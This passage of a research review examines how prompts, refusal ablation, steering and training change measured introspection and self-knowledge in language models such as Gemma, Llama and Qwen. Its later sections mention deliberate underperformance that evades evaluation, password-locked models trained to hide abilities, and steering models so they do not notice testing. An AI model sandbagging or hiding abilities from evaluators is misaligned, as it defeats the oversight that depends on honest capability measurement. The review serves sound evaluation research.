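On injection trials, Llama chose the two kinds of tampering about equally often, which the researchers count as a failure. They say their results are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularities.

The last row suggests that the question itself was too hard. On 55% of these trials, Llama said that nothing had happened, even though the manipulation was in plain sight at the top of the prompt. It may have misunderstood the three options, or simply be bad at questions of this form. In either case, its failure to classify injections is weak evidence about its access to its activations. Llama also chose "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after an instruction, so its answers carry some information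 about the source, although they varied a lot between concepts.

The injections in the main test may also have been unusually hard to distinguish from text. The researchers tried many layers and kept the settings that produced the most correct answers, which for Llama meant layer 2 of 80. Adding a bread vector to the words of the question at that layer is probably similar to mixing the word "bread" into them. *Latent Introspection* points out that instructions in the prompt also change the activations, so a model that confuses them with injections may have access to its state but be unable to identify where that state came from.

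None of these replies justifies taking "I detect an injected thought" literally. In these models, it seems to mean something closer to "something here is unusual". Singh and colleagues don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach models to tell the two kinds of tampering apart. They add that even a model that learned to do this would not have shown that it represents its own states as states.

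### When the answer is already in the input

An instruction in the prompt gives the model something to read, and in some other tests of introspection the input gives away the whole answer. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in which a model has to predict labels that come from its own activations. The labels are made in three steps:

1. A simple classifier learns from the model's activations to separate descriptions of ethical and unethical acts.
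2. The classifier's direction gives every description a score, and the researchers divide the scores into high and low.
3. The model sees examples with these labels and has to label new descriptions.

Llama-3.1-8B is good at predicting the labels that a classifier assigns to descriptions of acts based on the model's own activations. It could do this without reading its activations, because the labels largely follow whether the act was ethical, which anyone can judge from the description. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. The direction learned from shuffled labels is arbitrary, but it still gives each description a definite score based on the activations, so a model with access to them could in principle still do the task.

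Ji-An and colleagues had also derived labels from the main directions in which the activations vary, without using ethics. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these labels from the word representations that enter the network's first layer, and the classifiers did at least as well as the model. The same approach worked on a task about conflicts between a model's knowledge and statements in the prompt. Given only the names involved, such as "Paris" and "Rome", a classifier predicted the strength of Gemma's belief in the correct answer with 55% accuracy, compared with 48% for Gemma itself.

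So a model can succeed on these tasks without access to its activations. The shuffled labels are weaker evidence that the access is missing, because the network may never use an arbitrary direction, and a model could be unable to report that direction but able to report others. In the injection test, the model can't infer the answer from the text, as long as the control trials use identical text.

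### Which controls need repeating?

Several of these explanations become more plausible when researchers try harder to elicit introspection, so a model that passes a control by default may fail it after they change its prompt or training.

| Explanation | What makes it more plausible | Control to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidence in "no" | Anything that weakens the default "no", such as an encouraging document, refusal ablation or affirming preference pairs | Injections during unrelated questions that start at a similar probability of "yes" |
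| A shortcut from the disturbance to the answer | Training on labelled injections | New kinds of vectors and new answer words |
| Odd-looking conversation | Stronger or later injections | The same question about another model |
| Sensitivity to anything unusual | Anything that makes the model readier to report | Instructions to think about a concept, without an injection |

*Latent Introspection* used noise as a control. The noise had almost no effect under most prompts, but with the vague question and the poetic document it raised the probability of "yes" by 10.9 points. The concept vectors raised it by 45.1 points there, so noise doesn't explain most of the effect. Still, a researcher who had tested noise under only one prompt would probably have missed the exception. Training can also cause wrong "yes" answers, as it did with Thompson and colleagues' smaller adapters.

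False-positive rates alone can't settle whether the extra detections come from introspection. The 7.3% rate for Gemma after refusal ablation comes from trials on which nothing unusual happened. In Singh and colleagues' test, the default model had no false positives on such trials but still called nearly half of the instruction trials injections. If refusal ablation increased that mistake as much as it increases correct detections, the extra "yes" answers would show that the model reports oddities more freely, rather than that it has better access to its own activations.

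## Do other kinds of self-knowledge also depend on how they are elicited?

In concept injection experiments, researchers ask a model about something that practically never happens outside a laboratory. They can also ask about things that arise in ordinary use, such as the model's confidence in an answer, its readiness to refuse a request, or the answer it is about to give, and they can often check these reports by running the model. If these results also change with the question or the scoring, the gap between default and best elicitation isn't limited to planted concepts. Trained denial should matter less here, though, because few of these tests involve asking a model whether it has thoughts.

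### Predicting a refusal

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse a request, then sent the same request in a new conversation and recorded whether they refused. The 300 requests ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each came in three wordings. A hit is a correctly predicted refusal, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that didn't happen. A negative criterion means that a model predicts refusal too readily.

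| Model | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |

(Llama's d′ is probably too high. It wrongly predicted a refusal for 31% of the requests it consistently answered, while its d′ and c together imply about 22%.)

The models predicted their own refusals very well when asked a plain question, with no extra training. But most of the answers can be guessed from the requests alone, since anyone who knows how AI assistants behave can guess that a model will explain a chemistry lesson and refuse to help build a bomb. Gondil didn't ask a second model to predict the first one's refusals, so the results don't show privileged access.

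Requests that a model refuses in one wording and answers in another are a better test. For these, always predicting the more common outcome would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 66.0% on the requests it usually answered and 69.1% on those it usually refused, so it could hardly predict which wordings would change its response. The Claude models scored between 75% and 79%, which may be a little better than always predicting the more common outcome, but each had fewer than 40 such requests. Gondil also reports a steep fall in d′ for these requests, but that comparison is unreliable because calculating d′ requires some refusals, and there are almost none among the requests a model consistently answers.

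The study used only one question format, so it can't show how much the wording matters, but it does show that scoring can greatly affect measured accuracy. The main analysis counts partial refusals as refusals. If only full refusals count, the same predictions give GPT-5.2 an accuracy of 56.8% instead of 88.9%, while Llama's accuracy hardly changes (79.7% instead of 80.0%).

Trained reluctance doesn't seem to hide self-knowledge here. Of Sonnet 4's 63 errors in predicting whether it would refuse, 60 were refusals that it predicted but didn't make. Safety training seems to have made this model too ready to say it would refuse, whereas it supposedly makes models less ready to report injected thoughts.

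### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether models could predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. In a typical question, the model was given the start of a sentence and had to predict the second character of its own continuation. Models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Before training, they did about as well as always giving the most common answer to that type of question. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 solved examples, its accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

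That many examples could simply have taught GPT-4o facts about its own habits. To check, Binder and colleagues trained other models on the same facts:

| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could, and more examples didn't close the gap. The researchers then changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour with 1,000 answers from a Claude model, none of which involved predictions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. So at least part of what the model used to predict itself was not in the prediction examples.

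Training therefore raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 17 percentage points. A likely reason for the poor performance before training is that the model must work out its answer internally and then extract a property of it, and ordinary text gives it little practice at that. This explanation fits the trained models' failure to predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. Trained denial is an unlikely reason, because the answer is a letter or a number, not a claim about an inner life.

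The trained skill was narrow. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer under pressure from a user, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting Llama's behavior. Training also didn't consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) later questioned the comparison between models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They point out that a model may predict itself better than a very different model can simply because the two differ. The advantage runs in both directions, so it doesn't come from one model being stronger, but it could still come from the difference between them. A nearly identical second model would be a better control.

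Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, found some self-prediction in models that had not been trained for it. In his Second Chance Game, a model reads a question it has answered before, is told that its answer was wrong, and must give a different one. It doesn't see the earlier answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more often when told they were wrong than when told only that the answer had been lost. This held on both sets of questions, and random guessing, implausible choices and added noise did not explain the difference. Even the best models made only about half of the extra changes that perfect self-prediction would produce.

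Before training, GPT-4o scored barely above the simple guessing strategy in Binder's test, yet it had some success in this game. The game may be easier because avoiding an answer doesn't require naming its second character. The instruction to choose differently might also lower the probability of whichever option is currently most likely, without the model representing that option as its own earlier answer.

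### Acting on confidence instead of stating it

Psychologists can't ask animals how sure they are, but they can let them skip a test. Ackerman adapted this idea in the Delegate Game. The model first sees 50 questions with its own answers and learns which of them a teammate got right. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. A model trained to deny having inner states can still play this game well, because it never has to say anything about itself.

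Ackerman tested 17 models, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as a question's topic and length. A model's decision to answer was weakly related to whether it had got the question right earlier (a partial correlation of at most 0.3, where 1 would be perfect). The decision was more closely related to how evenly the model had spread its probability over the possible answers, with a correlation of almost 0.5 in the best model. Visible signs of difficulty often predicted the decisions at least as well as either measure of confidence.

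He also asked models directly how confident they were that they would get each question right. These ratings depended more on visible difficulty than the game decisions did, and in most cases they were less closely related to the models' own probabilities. Models therefore seem to show somewhat more self-knowledge when they act on their confidence than when they state it. Changing the form of the game made only a modest difference. Without a teammate, a model's decisions to pass tracked general difficulty more closely, by 0.07 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models did give confidence ratings, so refusal is a poor explanation for the ratings' weakness. The models may have stated the confidence that such a question would normally deserve.

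Some effects of post-training remain in the game. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate who had got every question right, and OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering. The game avoids the stock denial, but a model's choices still depend on its criterion, the signal detection term for how confident it must be before it answers. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in Lindsey's injection test, did poorly. When it was free to explain its decisions, it sometimes made up its own earlier score, which suggests that these explanations didn't come from a real signal of confidence.

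In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) show how much the instructions can affect the results of a test like this. They told models to abstain from a question if their confidence was below a stated threshold. The prompt they used for GPT-4o failed with Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. They then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of these, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers chose one that made it abstain on all of them.

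Refusal can't explain the first result, because Gemma's mistake was to answer too often. But the paraphrase may not have improved Gemma's access to its own confidence. No model can be more than 100% confident, so at that threshold Gemma only has to follow the instruction and abstain every time. The researchers chose the prompt that made Gemma follow the instruction most reliably, which suited their purpose but is weak evidence about self-knowledge.

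In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's activations towards low or high confidence and then gave it the option to abstain. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is a large effect, and it doesn't depend on self-report. However, they built the steering vector from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its probability of abstaining. The vector may therefore have pushed Gemma directly towards or away from abstaining, which would be a form of the causal bypassing that is also a problem for injection experiments.

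### Does a stated judgement match the output probabilities?

A language model can show what it has learned about grammar in two ways. Researchers can ask which of two sentences is better English, or they can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the sentences themselves. Song and colleagues did both with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using pairs that differ in one detail, so that one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. The preference according to the output probabilities is

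log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

and the stated preference is the corresponding difference between the two possible replies, averaged over both orders of the sentences.

Output probabilities and stated judgements both gave high accuracy, but they often disagreed about individual pairs. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Output probabilities worked better in models below 70 billion parameters, and stated judgements worked better in larger ones. A plain question therefore underestimates the small models but not the large ones. Answering a question about a sentence is an extra task on top of knowing the language, and small models are worse at it. Refusal is not a plausible cause, because nobody trains models to deny that they can judge a sentence.

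One study tested for introspection by checking whether a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. Some of the models compared differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The preferences did not match the model's own probabilities any better. The result was the same when models chose between continuations of nonsense sentences and random word sequences, where there was no correct answer to know. This weakens the objection that a model has no reason to consult its own probabilities when the question is about English rather than about the model.

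This is a null result for models that had no training on the task, so it doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, who found an advantage only after training. But it shows that stated judgements can be accurate without being reports of the state researchers want to know about.

Output probabilities can also underestimate what a model knows. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 newer models on sentences whose meaning depends on stress. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to her friend, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Output probabilities were above chance in every model. But in the larger Gemma 4 models, asking the model to choose between the two sentences worked much better, with a best result of 95.3%.

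Pasternak suggests that models rarely produce capitals or bold type unless asked, and that this disturbs the probabilities of both sentences. When he replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, the probability method lost more accuracy than choosing between the sentences did. Choosing was then significantly better in twelve cases, up from five.

Asking about one sentence at a time gave lower scores than offering both, and the scores were close to chance with the random symbols. A general reluctance to say "yes" can't explain the low scores by itself, because the scoring compares the model's readiness to say "yes" to the good and the bad sentence, so the reluctance would cancel out. Godet's sentence-localization task may also benefit from letting the model compare the options directly.

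### Stated confidence and measured confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence with the same two methods. They can ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, or read the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared these methods in five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they read its probability. The figures below are the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5.

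| Text before the answer | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The prompt that produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence is clearly better in the first row and worse in the second. The better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only clear cases. This measure depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so a general shift towards higher or lower confidence can't have caused the change. If the figures came from two equally wide bell curves, d′ would rise from about 0.24 to about 0.99. Most of the change came from the instruction, and larger models of up to 72 billion parameters showed it too.

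Refusal can't explain an effect on token probabilities, because researchers read them without asking the model to report anything. The effect also leaves researchers with no neutral measure of confidence against which to judge what a model says. Kim and Kang recommend reading the probability under the same prompt in which the score will be used.

Stated confidence was unreliable in other ways. When the researchers supplied an answer for the model to rate, its confidence was only 0.056 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. On one set of questions, writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of an accepted alternative raised confidence by 0.114. According to Kim and Kang, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) shows that chat models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than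 when it seems to come from the user.

Post-training does distort these reports, but by making them overconfident. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how instruction tuning and reinforcement learning push stated confidence towards the top of the scale. Its method reads an estimate of accuracy from the model's activations and steers the stated confidence to match, which reduces calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The activations evidently contain better information about accuracy than the model's statements do. But the improvement doesn't show that the model could use this information unaided, because the researchers' method makes the adjustment.

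Stated confidence also carries information that the probabilities don't. Kumaran and colleagues found that it helped predict whether a model would abstain even after they controlled for the probabilities, although it was worse at separating correct from incorrect answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) likewise argues that a model's reported confidence is more closely related to what the model will do next than to whether it is right. A test that scores confidence only against the correct answers could therefore miss an accurate report of how committed the model is.

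### What carries over from concept injection?

Other kinds of self-knowledge also depend on how they are elicited. In every area where researchers compared several methods, the choice of method changed the result, sometimes enough to reverse which model or measure looked better. The sizes of these effects are hard to compare with those from injection experiments because they include changes in accuracy, abstention and ranking. Some, such as the changes in Gemma's abstention or GPT-5.2's accuracy under strict scoring, may not reflect self-knowledge at all.

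Trained denial explains errors in other kinds of self-knowledge much less well. Two of Gondil's four models predict refusal too often, and the other two predict it only slightly too rarely. Stated confidence tends to be too high, and models have no obvious reason to deny that they can judge grammar. This evidence is indirect, since none of these studies removed refusal and measured again. Similar interventions sometimes made self-knowledge worse. Refusal ablation left the models Nguyen and colleagues tested almost unable to recognise their own earlier answers, and the bias vector that helped Gemma detect injections made it worse at spotting prefilled text. An intervention that improves reports of injected concepts therefore doesn't necessarily improve self-reports in general.

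The questions in most of these tests differ in their text, unlike the two kinds of trial in an injection experiment. Any competent reader can infer a good deal about what the model will do from a harmful request or an obscure question. If a new prompt improves the model's predictions of its own refusals or confidence, the model may only have become better at judging the request. Researchers could measure how much of the improvement comes from this by giving a second model the same prompt and having it predict the first model's behavior.

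Refusal ablation could help show whether a model predicts its refusals from its own current state or from what it has learned about AI assistants, because ablation changes the behaviour the model has to predict. After ablation, a model that uses its current state should predict fewer refusals, while one that relies on what it has learned would keep predicting refusals it no longer makes.

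## When does success under special elicitation justify calling a model capable?

At injection strength 2, the released Gemma 3 27B reports about one injection in ten, and after refusal ablation it reports almost two in three. People who accept both figures can still disagree about whether the released model can detect injections, because they mean different things by "can". Some think that one valid success proves the ability, however the experimenter obtained it. Others count only what the unaltered model does. More cautious people won't answer until they know which elicitation methods are allowed.

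### Is one success enough?

Someone who fails a driving test in thick fog may still be able to drive. Following Chomsky, psychologists and linguists call what a person is able to do *competence*, and what they do on a given occasion *performance*. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines. A system may fail a test because of a constraint that has little to do with the ability being tested, so a fair comparison between humans and machines must allow for the constraints on each.

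The demands of a task often limit how well a model performs on it. In *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*, Hu and Frank (2024) found that models scored lower when the same abilities were tested with more demanding methods, and that the gap was largest in models with fewer parameters and less training. Consistent with this, a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf warn against taking such failures as proof that a model lacks competence. They also warn against dismissing a model's way of doing a task merely because humans do it differently.

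A model can fail a task for many reasons even when it has the ability. A success is harder to explain without the ability, at least in an injection experiment, where trials with and without an injection share the same text. On the simplest view, a model can do a task if it does so reliably under at least one set of conditions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* seems to rely on something like this view when it describes Gemma's ability as underelicited by default.

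The simple form counts successes that don't show introspection. Suppose a prompt tells the model to say "yes" on odd-numbered trials, and the experimenter happens to inject concepts on those trials only. Every answer will be correct, but the model has only shown that it can tell odd numbers from even ones. Or suppose someone trains a classifier on the base model's activations and uses the classifier's output to produce the "yes". Detection might be nearly perfect, but the classifier, rather than the model, would be detecting the concepts.

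A success therefore shows that a model is capable only if it comes about in the right way. Philosophers have long tried to capture this by saying that you can do whatever you would do if you tried. A language model may not try in any ordinary sense, but we can count an answer as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task explains the answer better than aiming at anything else would. The model has the ability if its attempts reliably succeed in at least one set of conditions.

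An evaluator can test what an answer depends on by changing the conditions. The answer should change when something relevant changes, and only then. In an injection experiment, the injection is relevant and the trial number is not. The odd-number prompt fails this test because the answers stay the same when the experimenter moves the injections to even-numbered trials. Gemma mostly passes, but the label "Trial 30" makes it report apples when nobody injected them.

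This means that an answer that isn't an attempt, such as a stock denial, no longer counts as a failure. Evaluators should decide in advance what counts as an attempt and report how many answers they excluded. This is difficult with Gemma, because evaluators can't tell any stock denials from honest reports by the text alone.

The conditional also has a well-known weakness. If post-training were so thorough that no prompt could get a model to attempt a report, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. But it would be strange to say that the model can report injections when nothing could make it do so.

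### Is an altered model still the same model?

Someone who counts only the unaltered model can accept all this and still object that refusal ablation produces a different system. Researchers usually identify a language model by its architecture and weights, which fix the function it computes. A new prompt changes only the input to this function, while refusal ablation, a bias vector or a trained adapter changes the function itself. On this view, any success after such a change belongs to the new system, not to the Gemma that people use.

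Side effects strengthen the objection. With the bias vector, Gemma's answers disclose much less often that it used a hint. After training on labelled injections, the smaller Gemma 2 9B lost most of its ability at school mathematics. Changes this large make it harder to treat success under these methods as evidence of what the original model could already do.

But some altered models differ from the original more than others, and researchers can partly measure how much. Gemma's detection circuit survives refusal ablation, whereas the bias vector shifts more of the detection to other parts of the network. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced one path through the network when "bread" was injected, from a feature for food preferences in layer 37, through features for sentence subjects and for the boundary between a question and its answer, to a feature in layer 60 that usually precedes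 a "yes". On this evidence, the refusal-ablated model is a better guide to the released model's detection than the model with the bias vector.

Taken strictly, the objection also rules out the whole experiment. No one deploys Gemma with a vector for "bread" added to layer 37, so every injection trial already tests an altered system. It is reasonable to reply that the injection is the stimulus and everything else is the model. But that makes the line between the model and its circumstances partly a convention, and an evaluator has to say where it lies.

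It is sensible to treat whatever stays fixed across all the intended uses as part of the system under test. For a company assessing its chat product, that includes the hidden instructions and the output filters. Suppose a filter replaced every claim about inner states with a stock denial. It would then be true both that the product never reports an injection and that the model behind the filter still could.

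Altering a model in a way that carries little information about the task can provide indirect evidence about the original model. This evidence can mislead, but it is some of the best available.

### Capable under which elicitations?

Claims about what a model can do could specify the set of elicitations they cover, just as a chemist who calls a substance soluble can specify the solvent and temperature. Let E be such a set, and let C(E) be the best score that any elicitation in E produces, counting only results that pass the controls. Adding elicitations to E can raise C(E) but cannot lower it. A finding that a model is capable under E therefore still holds when the set grows, but a finding that it is not capable may be overturned.

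*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses a similar definition, under which a model shows introspective awareness in a given setting only if the detection rate there exceeds the false-positive rate.

If the set of allowed elicitation methods is large enough, every model will count as capable. With unlimited training on labelled injections, almost any network could probably learn to detect them. The set therefore needs limits, such as caps on the number of solved examples and trained parameters, and people will disagree about where to put them. Some may also reasonably object that a list of conditions doesn't answer the yes-or-no question of whether a model is capable.

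Even so, this seems the best way to report results. It includes the other two views as special cases, one with a very small set of elicitations and the other with a very large one. It also replaces a dispute about the word "capable" with a question about which set matters, which depends on how someone wants to use the answer.

### What is the verdict for?

A safety assessor usually wants an upper bound on what a model can do, because missing an ability is the more serious mistake. A success under an odd prompt therefore counts, and so does an internal signal that the model never reports, because the model might act on it without saying so. Even the upper bound could be too low if a model deliberately underperforms, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* concedes that its methods would not detect this. Some researchers have proposed steering a model's activations so that it doesn't realise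 it is being tested, but *Latent Introspection* warns against assuming that such a method works if it depends on the model not noticing the steering.

The assessor also needs to test the kinds of injected state that matter for the assessment. *Latent Introspection* describes an experiment in which a misaligned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the opening of a conversation, and the ordinary model was then asked about it. The probability of "yes" rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points on the introspection questions, but by 11.9 points on control questions without a clear answer. A model's success at detecting injected concepts such as cats and bread may therefore be weak evidence that it can detect the states that worry an assessor most.

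Someone who relies on a model's self-reports needs the default rate, because their answers come from the default model. If half of all trials have an injection and the released Gemma says "no" at strength 2, there is still a 47% chance that there was an injection, so the answer is almost uninformative. After refusal ablation, that chance is 28%.

The ablated model would be no better as an alarm for rare events. At the published rates of 63.8% for correct detections and 7.3% for false positives, a million trials with one injection per 1,000 would produce about 640 correct reports and 73,000 false ones, so fewer than one report in a hundred would be correct. This supports the advice in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* to treat self-reported detection as an auxiliary signal, not an authority, wherever safety is at stake.

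Comparing models on the same prompt can be unfair, because the choice of prompt can determine which one does better. Under the accurate description of the experiment, Llama-3.3-70B does far better than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without the explanatory document and far worse with it. Firestone's point about constraints suggests searching equally hard for each model's best conditions instead.

### How much does picking the best prompt inflate the result?

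Searching for a good prompt can also inflate measured accuracy. Suppose an evaluator tries 24 useless prompts on a model that says "yes" at random half the time. With 50 injection trials and 50 control trials per prompt, each measured balanced accuracy has a standard error of five percentage points. The best of 24 independent results will on average be about 1.95 standard errors above the true value of 50%, so the best prompt will appear to reach almost 60%.

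The 84% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is also the best of 24, but this kind of noise can't explain much of it, because the researchers read probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, and two quite different prompts both reached about 84%. A bigger worry is that the test covered only nine concepts. A prompt that works best for cats, death and programming may not work best for others, and measuring the same nine more precisely won't reveal that.

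The 24 prompts aren't independent experiments either, since each shares its framing with five others and its document with three. *Latent Introspection* accounted for this when testing whether detection and identification improve together. It reshuffled whole framings and whole documents in all 17,280 possible ways to see how often chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as the observed one.

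The misalignment experiments show how selecting one result can mislead. On average, the misalignment vector produced no convincing detection. But with the poetic framing and no document, the probability of "yes" rose by 32.9 points, compared with 0.7 points on the control questions. Reported alone, this would look like strong evidence that the model can detect misalignment in itself. The researchers reported it as an exception in exploratory work, and readers should treat it as one until someone replicates it with new vectors.

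Choosing a layer or strength by its results can inflate scores, just as choosing a prompt that way can. The default layer and strength for Gemma were chosen because they gave the highest rate of detection with correct naming. This probably inflates the 38.2% figure very little, because it is based on 500 concepts with 100 trials each. The bias vector was tested on 100 concepts not used in its training, but its main reported gains come from the best of several layers on those same 100 concepts, so they may be slightly too high.

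The remedy is to choose the elicitation method on one set of concepts and report results on another. This is easy with 500 concepts, but nine are too few to split well, so it is better to collect more.

### A procedure for evaluators

The order of the steps matters, because choices made after seeing the results can make almost any model look capable.

1. Fix the definition. Decide which conditions a report must meet to count as introspection, and which states and concepts the verdict will cover. Because some concepts are much easier to detect than others, a verdict about "injected concepts" needs a sample that nobody chose for being easy, and a verdict about real use needs states that occur in real use.
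2. Run enough control trials for the rule of three to give a useful limit, and spread them over many wordings.
3. Score declining separately from reporting that nothing was found, on control trials as well as injection trials.
4. Choose the prompt, layer and strength on one set of concepts, and report the results on another.
5. Try interventions in order of how much they reveal about the task. Start with prompts, continue with refusal ablation and preference pairs about inner states, and leave training on solved trials until last. Record where detection first appears. An assessor who wants the upper bound should carry on after that.
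6. Repeat the controls under each intervention.
7. Audit the side effects. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recommends measuring refusals of harmful requests and checking for unusual claims under prompts that invite confabulation. The audit should be broad. On one set of everyday and reasoning prompts, the bias vector left the length of Gemma's answers largely unchanged, but on the questions with hints it cut their length by about half.
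8. Give every model equal effort, measured by the number of prompts, settings and trials. Each model may end up with a different prompt.
9. Report the full range, including the default rate, the best valid result and everything that failed.

The eighth step applies to training too. DPO has a setting called β, which controls how closely the trained model must stay to its starting point. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers tried three values on OLMo-3.1-32B after supervised fine-tuning and three on Gemma's base version:

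| β | OLMo, detection minus false positives | Gemma base version, detection minus false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Not tried | +4.6 points |
| 0.01 | +5.8 points | +3.2 points |
| 0.1 | +14.4 points | −4.9 points |
| 0.5 | −0.3 points | Not tried |

The best of the three values for OLMo was the worst for Gemma. A researcher who found the best setting on OLMo and reused it on Gemma to keep the comparison fair would have concluded that DPO doesn't help Gemma's base model at all.

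### What does "not capable" require?

An evaluator who calls a model "not capable" should list the prompts, formats, layers, strengths and interventions they tried, because the label means that none of these revealed the capability. Someone who thinks the evaluator missed something can then try it.

The search also needs enough trials to rule out a difference that would matter. Suppose a model says "yes" on about 40% of trials of both kinds. Measuring the gap to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 740 independent trials of each kind. If a gap of two points would matter, it takes more than 4,600 of each. Without a stated margin, "no significant difference" may only mean that the experiment had too few trials.

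Finally, there should be no internal signal, meaning that nothing in the later layers that affects the answer differs between injection and control trials. The activations will still contain a trace of the concept, because the experimenter put it there. An evaluator could compare the logit lens readings of "yes" and "no", and reset parts of the network to see whether any of them affects the answer differently when there is an injection.

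An internal signal is enough to rule out a verdict of "not capable", but not enough to justify "capable". Ferrara could read injected emotions from a model's internal signals even though the model never named them, but no elicitation he tried made the model use that information well. The verdict in such a case should be "undecided".

Evaluators could also test the search itself, as Hofstätter and colleagues did with their password-locked models. An evaluator could train a model to detect injections, teach it to deny them unless it sees a password, and then run the whole search without the password. If the search fails on a model known to have the ability, its failure on another model is little evidence that the other model lacks it.

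### Verdicts on three models

The procedure gives the following results for the models with the most evidence. Gemma appears four times because its base version and altered versions need separate verdicts.

| Model | Main result | Verdict | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, base | Says "yes" on about 40% of injection trials and 42% of control trials | No ability found so far | Narrow search, with the dialogue written as plain text |
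| Gemma 3 27B, released | Detects 10.8% at strength 2 and 38.2% at strength 4, with no recorded false positives | Capable of detecting some concepts by default, but its "no" means little | Often mistakes an instruction to think about a concept for an injection |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal-ablated | Detects 63.8% at strength 2, with 7.3% false positives | The altered model is capable, and the released one probably withholds some reports | The harder controls haven't been repeated after ablation |
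| Gemma 3 27B, with bias vector | Detects at least 74.7% on 100 new concepts, with no false positives | The altered model is capable, but how much of this the released model could already do is uncertain | Trained on thousands of solved trials with the same question |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Balanced accuracy from 50.1% to 84%, depending on the prompt | Capable under some prompts, but not when asked plainly | Nine hand-picked concepts |
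| Llama-3.3-70B | Balanced accuracy of 75.2% when asked plainly, 37.9% with the explanatory document | Capable when asked plainly, but easily disrupted | Only three sets of steering vectors, against ten for Qwen |

"Capable" here means that the model's answers distinguish injection trials from control trials, which is enough to meet the permissive definition of introspection. Singh and colleagues require a model to represent its own states as states. None of these models has been shown to do this, so every verdict in the table would be "undecided" under their definition.

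The base version of Gemma comes closest to "not capable". At strength 4, its detection rate is 2.7 points below its false-positive rate, and no internal signal has turned up. It has been tested on enough trials, but there has been no adequate search for prompts or tasks that might elicit the ability. If it also failed a forced choice between sentences and a reasonable range of prompts, calling it "not capable" would be justified.

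The released Gemma detects some injections when asked plainly, so all three views of capability credit it with some ability, even the view that counts only the unaltered model. The altered versions matter for judging how much more it could do.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B needs a different prompt but no change to its weights. An assessor should record 84%, with a note about the nine concepts, while a user who wants to rely on the model's plain answers should use the 50% figure.

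The explanatory document made Llama say "yes" on nearly every control trial, which makes Llama's result harder to trust than if the document had merely failed to help. A general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the 75.2%, though, because in the study's grid an injection left Llama's answers to the unrelated control questions close to chance accuracy, as it should. But Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier model of the same size, couldn't reliably tell an injection from an instruction in the prompt, and Llama-3.3-70B may well share that weakness.

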